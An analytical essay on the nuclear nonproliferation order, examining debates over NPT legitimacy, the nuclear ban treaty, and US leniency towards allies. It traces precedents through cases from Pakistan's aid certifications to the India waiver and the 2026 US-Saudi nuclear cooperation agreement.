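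The critics disagree about how much hypocrisy damages the order. Craig and Ruzicka think it does little damage while most states feel safe under American dominance. If that dominance weakens, they expect vulnerable states to consider arming, and they doubt that appeals to a shared norm will persuade those states after decades of broken promises. Egeland rejects warnings that the NPT is about to collapse. He wrote in 2021 that support for it had never been higher, and that eight of the ten states that have ever built a nuclear explosive had done so by the end of the 1970s. In the 1970s, Bull and other experts expected proliferation or the breakdown of the regime to follow soon if the nuclear powers did not disarm. That forecast has not come true in the half century since, but most of that period passed under the American dominance that Craig and Ruzicka consider temporary.

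### How protest steadied the order

Egeland argues that decades of complaints that the powers have broken their promise have strengthened the order. He describes three periods when non-nuclear states challenged its legitimacy and gained new institutions or commitments: 1975 to 1978, 1991 to 1999 and 2013 to 2017. In his view, these states wanted to be recognized as equals as much as they wanted warheads removed.

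The first two periods followed a similar course. Non-nuclear states grew frustrated, a conference went badly, and protest spread. The nuclear powers then agreed to new forums or promises, and the protesters took part again with renewed hope. After the angry NPT review of 1975, the UN General Assembly held a special session on disarmament in 1978 and reformed the negotiating bodies. The campaigns of the 1990s produced an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons from the International Court of Justice and a treaty banning nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force. In 2000 the parties to the NPT agreed on thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament. Yet Egeland finds that multilateral negotiations have never led directly to the dismantling of a warhead. The protesters gained a larger role in discussing the hierarchy, and their participation helped to keep it respectable.

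Gibbons found little evidence that promises of disarmament had persuaded any state to join the NPT. This seems to conflict with Egeland's argument, but such promises may still calm existing members. A more serious problem is that Egeland later argued that the NPT was never close to collapse. If so, the concessions may not have been needed to save it. His argument is stronger as a claim about the treaty's legitimacy than about its survival. Without the concessions, most states might have stayed in the treaty but respected it less and done less to help enforce it.

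Concessions did not always work. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Struggle for Abolition*, a review of a later book by Egeland, the nuclear powers were more likely to head off a challenge if they acted before dissatisfied states lost respect for the regime.

The NPT's recent history fits this later version better than a simple cycle. Egeland observed in 2021 that review conferences had alternated between failure and agreement, producing agreed documents in 2000 and 2010 but not in 2005 or 2015. On that pattern the next conference should have succeeded, but it and the 2026 conference both failed. Quarrels among the great powers were partly responsible, so the failures don't prove that promises no longer reassure.

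### A treaty without two classes

The third wave of protest produced a treaty that the nuclear powers had not agreed to. Campaigners and diplomats who had helped to ban cluster munitions in 2008 sought to ban nuclear weapons too by stressing what the weapons do to people. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, station, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It has no cut-off date and no privileged class of members. A nuclear-armed state that joins must take its weapons out of operation immediately and destroy them on an agreed timetable.

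By late November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 more signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Together these are a majority of the world's countries, but 75 parties is well below the 122 countries that adopted the text. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. They stayed away from the treaty's first review conference, as did the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, all of which rely on American nuclear protection (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026)). The conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). Members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust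 fund to pay for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)).

The treaty's supporters used the old order's own rules to reject it, presenting a ban as one of the "effective measures" for disarmament that Article VI of the NPT calls for. Egeland describes this as taking the formal rules literally to break the unwritten rule that the nuclear powers decide when and how states negotiate about nuclear weapons. He points out that before 2017 the United States was a depositary, or official keeper, of every global nuclear weapons treaty in force, usually alongside Britain and the Soviet Union or Russia.

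Weak states do not usually try to change the international order. In *Hierarchy, revisionism, and subordinate actors*, Egel and Ward (2022) explain why some have tried. A state can challenge its own place in a hierarchy, which normally takes economic and military strength, or it can challenge the ideas that give high rank its meaning, which Egel and Ward call "subversive revisionism". If people come to see nuclear weapons as shameful, a country that owns them loses standing even though its arsenal is intact. Egel and Ward give decolonisation and the Cold War Non-Aligned Movement as earlier examples.

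They expect weak states to choose this course when ordinary reform has failed and when they have allies and arguments to draw on. Both conditions held here. The nuclear powers had not taken most of the thirteen steps of 2000, and the campaign against cluster munitions had supplied experienced organisers and a humanitarian argument that had already worked once. The task is much harder than it was for that campaign, because no state had built its security or its alliances around cluster munitions.

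Egel and Ward doubt that the treaty will directly persuade any nuclear power to disarm, but think it could have unpredictable effects elsewhere in the international order. Ritchie and Egeland take the nuclear powers' hostile reaction as a sign that the treaty threatens them. That is weak evidence, since a government may also attack a treaty that it considers futile but troublesome for its alliances. Stronger evidence would be a protected ally changing its policy, for example by refusing to host American weapons or by joining the treaty.

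The treaty is also less radical than its wording suggests. Ritchie notes that the states behind it regard the NPT as sacrosanct, partly because they value nonproliferation and partly because they base their own legal case on the NPT's Article VI. They therefore denounce nuclear privilege while still supporting the NPT, which created it. Some scholars want non-nuclear states to leave the NPT, but this idea has little political support.

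### Unequal rights or broken duties

If the five powers cut their arsenals steadily, never used them to threaten anyone and enforced the rules on friends and enemies alike, Walker and Nye would have few objections. Singh would still object, because India would remain in the lower class until the last warhead was gone. Members of the ban treaty would also object, mainly to the weapons themselves and only secondarily to the unequal right to own them. Their declaration calls nuclear weapons a threat to the security of every state, so they would be no happier if all states had them equally.

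The record is bad for the defenders even by their own standards. They can fairly cite the large fall in the world's warhead stockpile since its 1986 peak as reduced reliance on nuclear weapons. But more than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly said in November 2026 that the total was expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. Some of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have also stopped talking as if they held their weapons in trust. In 2007 British prime minister Tony Blair spoke of a "right to possess nuclear weapons", and in 2016 Russia's delegation at the United Nations claimed "absolute legitimacy" for the five states' weapons.

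A defender can reply that when the powers breach their duty, the right response is to press them to fulfill it, not to abandon an order that has kept the number of nuclear states low. This reply is reasonable as long as someone can apply that pressure. But the NPT gives its other members no way to punish the five, and each of the five has a veto in the Security Council, which is supposed to deal with violations.

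Exceptions for friends matter more to people who accept this conditional defence than to those who reject it. For those who think the two-class order is wrong in itself, India's waiver only moved one more country part of the way into the upper class. People who accepted the order because the great powers were supposed to manage it for everyone's benefit can object more specifically that Washington used its position to help a partner. That objection is most likely to come from governments that have kept and defended the rules, and the enforcers depend on those governments for votes, inspections and sanctions.

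## Whether friends of the enforcer are punished less

Scholars disagree about whether Washington in fact goes easier on its friends. Gavin holds that it opposed the bomb for friends and enemies alike, while Ritchie regards leniency towards friends as a normal part of the order. Counting punishments can't settle the disagreement, because a friend may go unpunished for different reasons. Washington may favour it, American officials may doubt that it means harm, or it may have dropped its plans at the first sign of opposition.

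### Three friends that built the bomb

The usual evidence for leniency is Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which were all useful to the United States during the Cold War and all built nuclear weapons. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, used declassified documents and interviews to argue that these cases are less exceptional than people think. The United States tried to stop each country from getting the bomb. When American officials realised they had failed, they made deals to prevent nuclear tests, public announcements, the assembly of usable weapons or the transfer of nuclear material to other states.

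The United States did put pressure on Israel at first. Kennedy feared that Israel's reactor at Dimona would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb, and American scientists visited the reactor during the 1960s. But in 1968 the United States agreed to sell Israel F-4 Phantom jets without requiring it to sign the NPT. A year later Nixon stopped asking Israel to sign, and in return Israel agreed to stay silent about its weapons. Macdonald, in the Maddux and Macdonald forum, suspects that Washington would have tied the jets to the treaty if Israel had been less valuable. She credits Rabinowitz and Miller with showing that American officials tried harder than most people had thought, but still believes those officials were less tough on valuable allies.

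South Africa was under American nuclear sanctions from 1975 to 1982 and built its weapons anyway. In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned Washington that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. It never openly tested a weapon. It dismantled its small arsenal around 1990 and admitted only in 1993 to having had it. Brands, another reviewer in the forum, thinks American pressure helped keep the weapons hidden until then.

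In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the southern seas. Many people suspected a South African test with Israeli help. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a debate about Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, the historian Jayita Sarkar lists Washington's deliberate public silence among the exemptions that she thinks Miller plays down. If the flash was a test, both countries had crossed the line that mattered most to Washington without being punished. But silence also fit the policy that Rabinowitz and Miller describe, because an accusation would have exposed both arsenals.

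The effect of the deals is hard to judge. Israel had its own reasons not to test, since a test might have provoked its neighbours and Moscow, and South Africa was already isolated. Pakistan did not test until 1998, but by the late 1980s the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of its enrichment programme, was selling centrifuge technology to Iran.

A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes the same understandings less kindly, as a "blind eye" to the three programmes as long as nobody tested. In that account, Washington put strategic and commercial interests first and disliked tests partly because they would have embarrassed American governments. The two descriptions are compatible, because officials can work hard to keep a friend's arsenal undeclared and untested while offering terms they would refuse an enemy. Washington has never offered to tolerate an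 undeclared Iranian arsenal in return for a promise not to test it.

### Pakistan from 1979 to 1990

American policy towards Pakistan was strict at first. In August 1978 Carter persuaded France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant, and in April 1979 the United States suspended all aid except food, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads*. The Symington amendment, which barred aid to countries developing nuclear weapons, required the suspension. Eight months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the amendment for six years, and the Reagan administration put together a $3.2 billion package of economic and military aid.

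In 1984 Reagan warned General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, not to enrich uranium above 5%, far below the level needed for a weapon. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) collects State Department documents that show a dispute inside the government over whether to enforce Reagan's "red lines". Officials also worried that India might attack Pakistan's nuclear plants first. When an American court tried Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani, for nuclear smuggling, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suspected that the State Department had influenced the outcome to avoid upsetting Pakistan.

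In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which let aid to Pakistan continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. The Symington amendment had penalised countries for working towards a bomb, whereas the new test was whether Pakistan had finished one. Pakistan could enrich uranium, buy parts abroad and perfect a design, and the president could still truthfully certify that it possessed no device. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that the wording favoured continued aid for this reason.

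Reagan certified Pakistan in October 1986, when intelligence reports already described dramatic progress towards a weapon. In July 1987 American authorities arrested another Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, on charges of buying nuclear supplies illegally. A second law, the Solarz amendment, already provided for cutting off aid to a country that smuggled nuclear goods out of the United States. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, wanted to cut military and economic aid. He argued that other governments would take anything less as "business as usual". According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of one of his memos, Pakistan had already crossed the enrichment line, and Adelman thought ignoring this would further damage the president's credibility.

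The State Department took the other side. Secretary of State George Shultz recommended in November that Washington certify Pakistan again, Adelman (1987) told the president in *Certification on Pakistan*. Reagan did so in December. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, administration officials had found that Zia "lied" about Pakistan's nuclear work, and this finding conflicted with the priority they gave to Afghanistan. They were also worried. Dawn's *US found Zia ul Haq most patriotic liar on nukes*, which reports on similar documents, describes repeated warnings to Zia that Congress could end the aid.

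The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan again that autumn, although his officials knew it had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. In October 1990 he declined to certify it, and the aid stopped.

Pakistan was eventually penalised, but it was exempt during the years when sanctions might have stopped it from building a bomb. That judgement is less certain if, as the political scientist Christine Fair argues in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, Pakistan became a covert nuclear power well before 1990, perhaps as early as 1979. An earlier date makes the certificates look worse, but it also means that Washington gave up less by signing them, since sanctions would have had less left to prevent.

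The 1990 aid cut-off also had a drawback, because it left Pakistan with much less to lose by testing. Pakistan tested in May 1998, within weeks of India's tests.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Washington was lenient because of the war. Pakistan's programme was more advanced in 1990 than in 1989, so even a president who cared only about the law would have found certification harder. The easing of 1981 is clearer evidence, because Pakistan had done nothing since April 1979 to reassure anyone about its intentions, and the main change was that the United States now needed it.

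### The friends who never started

American sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the cases in which Washington imposed them. Miller found that they halted an ongoing weapons programme in 3 of 22 such cases. The failures included Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, South Africa, and North Korea from 2002.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that this low rate is to be expected if the threat of sanctions works. A government that depends on American trade, aid or troops has a lot to lose, so it will usually decide against a weapons programme before there is anything to punish. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that can do without the United States, and sanctions have little effect on them. Washington therefore imposes most of its sanctions where they are least effective, while its successes with dependent states, which are often its friends,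 rarely appear in the record of sanctions imposed.

The same selection makes it hard to tell whether an enforcer spares its friends. Suppose ten friends of an enforcer and ten other states all want a bomb. The numbers below are invented.

| What the enforcer does | Friends that start a programme | Friends punished | Others that start a programme | Others punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens everyone, and most friends back down | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
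| Spares nearly all its friends | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The punishments are the same in both cases, with one friend and eight others punished. The second row also includes nine unpunished friends who are absent from the first. Detecting favouritism therefore requires counting the programmes that friends started and seeing what happened to them.

Miller tested his argument using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the mid-1970s, Congress made the threat believable by passing laws that committed the United States to cut off aid to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. After these laws, states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, according to Brown University's profile of his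 work, *Nicholas Miller*. Only Iran and Iraq have done so since, and neither relied much on the United States.

South Korea and Taiwan started programmes even though they depended heavily on the United States. Miller argues that they did so because they started before the new laws and did not expect to be penalised. Both backed down once Washington made the threat of sanctions clear. He expects sanctions to work this way when a government has underestimated how likely they are or how much they will hurt.

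The pattern could have other causes. An ally with American troops on its soil has less need for a bomb, so it may hold back because it feels safe rather than because it fears sanctions. Miller's comparison of periods partly answers this, because many allies already had American protection before the mid-1970s and some still started programmes. But other things changed at about the same time. Macdonald points out in the Saunders and colleagues roundtable that the main suppliers began to coordinate their export controls in those years. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who also took part, notes that the NPT had only recently entered into force. Miller's result holds when he controls for which states had joined, but the treaty may have made sanctions easier to justify even against those that had not.

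More fundamentally, Sarkar doubts that the United States could hurt its allies as much as Miller assumes, because its economic position weakened in the 1970s and it needed Western Europe and Japan to help manage the world economy. She also thinks it odd to call a policy universal when officials suspended it for Pakistan. Miller accepts that officials put the Afghan war first, but he does not think this shows a lack of commitment to nonproliferation.

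Both can be right about different groups of friends. The record since about 1980 resembles the first row of the table for states that had not yet started a programme. The second row better describes Pakistan, Israel and South Africa, whose programmes were already under way when the threat became credible. Friends therefore seem to have faced strong pressure not to start, and those already too far along to stop got better terms than an enemy would have. Neither the number of friends punished nor the treatment of those three states is enough to show this on its own.

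### Suspicion and favouritism

An enforcer might also punish two violators differently because it trusts one of them more. Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, argues that governments judge a violator partly by the other agreements it has joined. They learn little from NPT membership alone, since nearly every state belongs, and more from membership in several agreements with different demands. Kaplow counts seven possible arrangements under the NPT's inspection system alone, from no safeguards agreement to a comprehensive agreement with an additional protocol. States have missed the NPT's eighteen-month deadline for a safeguards agreement by more than eight years on average.

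A government that has joined many such agreements has probably given something up to do so. If it is later found working on a bomb, others may think diplomacy will be enough to change its mind. They may also expect it to do less harm if it gets one, because it seems less likely to sell the technology or threaten its neighbours. Kaplow therefore expects enforcers to reserve sanctions and military strikes for violators that have joined few agreements.

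To test this, he used membership of 22 nuclear agreements to score every state in each year. The method resembles how political scientists place legislators on a scale by their votes, and it gives more weight to the agreements that best separate strong supporters from weak ones. He then paired each state that had a weapons programme or an arsenal with every possible enforcer for each year from 1957 to 2001, which produced 30,652 observations for the analysis of sanctions. Enforcers threatened or imposed sanctions in only about 0.6% of the observations and considered or launched an attack on nuclear facilities in only about 0.1%.

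States with higher scores were less likely to face sanctions or to have an enforcer consider attacking them. Among the pairs where punishment was a serious possibility, moving from one standard deviation below the average score to one above cut the chance of sanctions by about 9 percentage points and the chance that an enforcer would consider an attack by about 10.

Membership of the NPT itself had the opposite effect, making the odds of sanctions between four and eight times those for a non-member, depending on the version of the model. Legal scholars would expect this, since a member that seeks a bomb breaks a promise that an outsider never made. It also complicates the charge that Washington favoured Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which were all outside the treaty while they built their weapons. Washington may have been milder with them partly because they had violated less. But Kaplow's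 theory predicts harsh treatment for states that stayed out of most agreements, so the fact that these three joined few of them can't explain why Washington accepted their arsenals.

Suspicion is a judgement about what a state will do, so it should change with new evidence about the state's conduct. Favouritism depends on the state's value to the enforcer. Both can lead to the same decision because governments tend to trust their friends. The best test would compare two violators, one a friend of the enforcer and one not, with similar treaty records and equally advanced programmes. If both received the same punishment, suspicion would be enough to explain it.

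Kaplow's statistics allow a rough version of this comparison, because they control for treaty records and the state of each programme. Enforcers were still less likely to punish states that voted as they did at the United Nations, in every version of the model and for both sanctions and attacks. An alliance with a nuclear-armed state also seemed to protect a violator, but the effect was clear in only two of the eight versions. These results make it unlikely that treaty records alone explain who was punished. They don't prove favouritism, because a government may sincerely believe that a state that votes with it is less dangerous. The data also cover all enforcers together, so they are weak evidence about the United States in particular.

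Kaplow also identified weapons programmes with hindsight, so his data include some governments that escaped punishment because nobody knew what they were doing. To check whether this affected his findings, he left out programmes that had run for less than one, two and five years, and the findings did not change.

The effect of friendship is easier to isolate when a single state becomes more or less useful to the enforcer while its conduct stays the same. Pakistan between 1979 and 1981 comes close to this. Washington lifted its sanctions, which it would have kept in place had it acted on suspicion alone. South Korea and Japan, by contrast, suggest that conduct matters, since both were American allies and Washington pressed much harder on South Korea, which had a weapons programme.

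Some of Sarkar's other examples suggest that friends of the United States were not the only states to escape punishment. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, and during the Iran–Iraq war the United States ignored the danger that Iraq's Osirak reactor could help it build a bomb. Neither country was a U.S. ally. Sarkar also asks whether American officials feared the Chinese and Indian tests more than the British and French ones because of who was testing. Miller replies that he found little sign of this in the documents. He thinks the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed American officials because they showed poorer countries that a bomb was within reach, and because China and India had rivals that did not yet have the bomb.

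Enemies can also be punished for reasons that have little to do with their nuclear programmes. A government that expects the same treatment whether or not it limits its nuclear programme has little reason to limit it. Miller (2019) recommends that the United States put nonproliferation ahead of its other disputes with a country, and not wait for changes in many areas of the country's behaviour before easing sanctions. In some cases, he adds, Washington may have to lift sanctions imposed for other reasons.

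## Whether an exception for one friend brings demands from others

Leniency towards a friend may weaken the nuclear order by giving other governments a precedent. This happens only if another government asks for terms it would not otherwise have sought, or if the enforcer finds an existing request harder to refuse. Citing the exception is not enough, because a government that already wants an enrichment plant will use any argument it can find.

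### The waiver for India

India could not meet the full-scope safeguards condition that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted in 1992 without giving up its weapons programme. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek to change both American law and the NSG's rule. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt India from the full-scope condition in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States then took the matter to the NSG.

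On 6 September 2008 the NSG agreed that suppliers could sell nuclear items to India for use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, even though India's military plants stayed closed to inspectors. According to the decision, India had undertaken in return to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept an additional protocol for the civilian ones, align its export controls with the NSG's, refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

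The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any participant could have blocked the waiver for India. In August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland asked for conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. American officials lobbied these governments at the highest level. France and Russia, which hoped to sell India reactors, backed the waiver. The day before the decision, India's foreign minister publicly repeated the country's commitment on testing, which the holdouts could cite to defend the decision at home. The final text provides for consultations if a supplier thinks they are needed, but it does not automatically end trade if India tests.

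Supporters, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued that the deal brought India closer to the rules after three decades of isolation had failed to disarm it. India had placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards by 2014, though six were already under inspection or due for it under earlier supply contracts. Critics replied that India had chosen which plants to open and could now import fuel for them, leaving more of its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Some critics also consider India's additional protocol weak (Arms Control Association, 2026). India moved closer to the rules on exports and civilian inspections, but it accepted no new limit on its arsenal. The commercial argument has proved weaker, because no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

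Few states could use the waiver as a precedent, because it solved a problem that only nuclear-armed states outside the NPT have. Two of them, Pakistan and Israel, sought similar treatment, but neither got a waiver. Pakistan asked Washington for a similar deal, and Bush answered in 2006 that Pakistan and India had "different needs and different histories". In 2007 Israel circulated a paper among the suppliers proposing that trade with states outside the treaty depend on general criteria, which Israel expected to meet. India and Pakistan both applied to join the NSG in 2016, and neither is a member.

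Many analysts see China's later reactor sales to Pakistan, beginning with two more at Chashma around 2010, as a response to the waiver. But China had supplied Pakistan since the 1990s, and it defended the Chashma sale as part of an agreement made before it joined the NSG in 2004.

The suppliers also narrowed India's exception in 2011, when they tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology. They made NPT membership one of the criteria for receiving it, which excluded India again despite its protests. In this case the precedent led to demands but few concessions, partly because the suppliers decide by consensus, which makes each new waiver hard to get.

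### What the Emirates reserved

An exception for an NPT member could lead many more states to seek the same treatment. The 2009 American agreement with the United Arab Emirates contains the most explicit link between one state's terms and another's. The Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing and accepted an additional protocol, a combination that American officials and members of Congress came to call the "gold standard".

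The Emirates protected themselves in an Agreed Minute attached to the agreement. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, their terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms and the Emirates ask for talks, the United States must consult them "regarding the possibility of amending" the agreement. Consultation is the only remedy, although the first phrase sounds like a guarantee. Washington could hold the talks and refuse to change the terms, and Congress would have to review any amendment. The minute applies only to the Middle East, so a concession to India or South Korea does not trigger it.

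According to Ganapathy's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, the Emirates complained after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran left Iran with an enrichment programme. Their legal claim was doubtful because that agreement was not an American supply deal with Iran. The Emirates did not begin to enrich, which is some evidence that a state can resent a neighbour's terms for years and still keep its own promise.

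The gold standard did not spread either. Washington accepted weaker terms from Vietnam, in an agreement that took effect in 2014, while still demanding a binding renunciation from Jordan and Saudi Arabia. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it did so because it was more worried about proliferation in the Middle East. Talks with both countries stalled. The exception for Vietnam did not oblige Washington to relax its terms elsewhere, but Saudi Arabia was not persuaded to accept strict terms by the Emirati example. The strict precedent's failure to spread gives some reason to doubt that a lenient one would spread quickly.

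### The Saudi text

American and Saudi ministers signed their 30-year agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of intermittent talks. Saudi Arabia may not use American supplies for military purposes, and it needs American consent to reprocess the spent fuel. The agreement doesn't require it to adopt the additional protocol.

Instead of the protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. The IAEA's board must approve this arrangement before cooperation begins. According to the Arms Control Association, the agreement does not appear to let inspectors demand access to an undeclared site. It also leaves out uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone.

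The two governments first carry out a two-year study of enrichment and conversion, the step that turns uranium into a gas for the centrifuges. They may then agree in writing to enrich uranium to 5% uranium-235 and, after a second study, to as much as 20%. Reactor fuel usually needs less than 5%. A weapon typically uses about 90%, but most of the work needed to enrich uranium to that level is already done at 20%.

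Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and operate so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuges. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) points out that the agreement contains no such terms. Two side letters remain secret. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free to pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

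The day after the deal was announced, President Trump posted that "there will be no enrichment of material" and that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel (FDD's *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026)). Neither condition is in the agreement he sent to Congress. Saudi Arabia has said it will join the accords only once there is an independent Palestinian state, according to IntelliNews' *Trump says Saudi nuclear deal bars enrichment, ties it to Abraham Accords*. If Trump holds to both conditions, other governments will be able to cite the agreement's text as a precedent for enrichment, but not any actual enrichment by Saudi Arabia.

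### The administration and its critics

The administration presents the agreement as good for both commerce and security. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises American jobs and exports while "upholding high standards" of nonproliferation. Davenport's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (2026) describes an earlier report to Congress, which argued that an American role would keep strategic competitors from gaining influence over the Saudi programme for decades. The same report set a goal of 20 nuclear business deals around the world, according to Gambrell's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* (2026).

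The best argument for the agreement is that the NPT already allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium under ordinary safeguards. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* reports the Saudi complaint that American demands treat NPT members unequally, and adds that Turkey and Egypt turned to Russia for reactors when they had no agreement with Washington. An American plant with some extra inspection might be safer than a Saudi one without it. But Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, and FDD finds no public evidence that China or Russia has offered it one. Rival companies' bids to build Saudi reactors are a reason to ease the terms for reactors, but a much weaker reason to offer enrichment.

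Critics are more worried because the buyer is Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The administration's assessment calls such remarks concerning but weighs them against repeated Saudi commitments to the NPT. In a November 2026 brief, the Arms Control Association urged senators to reject the agreement. It said the United States had never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it feared that other suppliers would make similar exceptions for American adversaries.

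That fear depends partly on how one reads the NSG's 2011 rule. The rule accepts a substitute, such as a regional accounting arrangement, while an additional protocol is "pending". That wording accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which have no additional protocols but inspect each other through a joint agency. Washington could argue that a bilateral arrangement approved by the board also qualifies. The weak point in that argument is the word "pending", since Saudi Arabia has refused the protocol. If the argument succeeded, an allowance made for two South American states would extend to a third country with much less inspection, and Russia or China could use the same reading for a partner of its own.

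The exception is also rare among American agreements. FDD counts 51 partner countries with an additional protocol in force and two without. A 2019 law requires the president to report to Congress before submitting an agreement with a country that lacks one, and the administration did so in November 2025. The next president who wants to omit the protocol will have to file the same report, but can cite this one as precedent.

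### Congress

Trump sent the Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block it (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote late that week or early the next. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. Even if it did, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber.

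Congress had therefore not stopped the agreement as of early December, and AGSI expected it to take effect later in the month. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the two senators have promised to keep trying to block the agreement or add restrictions. Congress can still attach conditions to exports, as it once did with China. If it later required Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol, the agreement would be a much less useful precedent for other countries, though Trump could veto that requirement too.

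### Enrichment and submarines in East Asia

South Korea's requests came before the Saudi agreement. Its 123 agreement with the United States, from 2015, allowed enrichment below 20% if a joint commission agreed, but Washington opposed using that option. In November 2025 the Trump administration reversed that position. The two governments have since been negotiating the scope of a South Korean programme, which will not use American technology, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington published the Korean concession a few days before it announced its nuclear framework with Saudi Arabia, so the Saudi exception can hardly have prompted it.

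South Koreans have usually cited the precedent of Japan, another American ally, which got Washington's advance consent to reprocess spent fuel in an agreement that took effect in 1988. South Korea asked for comparable treatment for years, and Washington kept refusing. Washington made nuclear concessions in 2025 as part of a wider bargain. South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and the same statement set out both the promise and the concessions. Japan's precedent shaped South Korea's request, but the timing of Washington's answer owed more to what South Korea could offer.

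The same statement approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. Ordinary safeguards agreements allow a non-nuclear-weapon state to withdraw nuclear material from inspection for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine propulsion, under arrangements with the IAEA. No such state had done this when Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021 that Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines. When President Lee Jae-myung asked Trump for submarine fuel in October 2025, he said that South Korea's diesel submarines could not track North Korean and Chinese vessels well enough. He based his request on threats, though Australia's deal had made such a request easier to imagine.

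Japan is a clearer example of one state citing another. In November 2025 its defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, mentioned the South Korean and Australian plans when he declined to rule out nuclear-powered submarines for Japan. He also mentioned that China already had them, so even he was pointing to a threat as well as a precedent.

### Telling imitation from common causes

Most predictions about the Saudi agreement concern Saudi Arabia's neighbours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emirates will want the same relaxed terms, and Henry Sokolski, an American nonproliferation specialist, adds Turkey and Egypt. An Israeli analyst told CNN (in a story carried by KQ2) that the deal would weaken the Emirati model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the deal could lead others to ask for similar treatment,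 but says much depends on how the two governments carry it out. Ganapathy does not expect the Emirates to renegotiate immediately.

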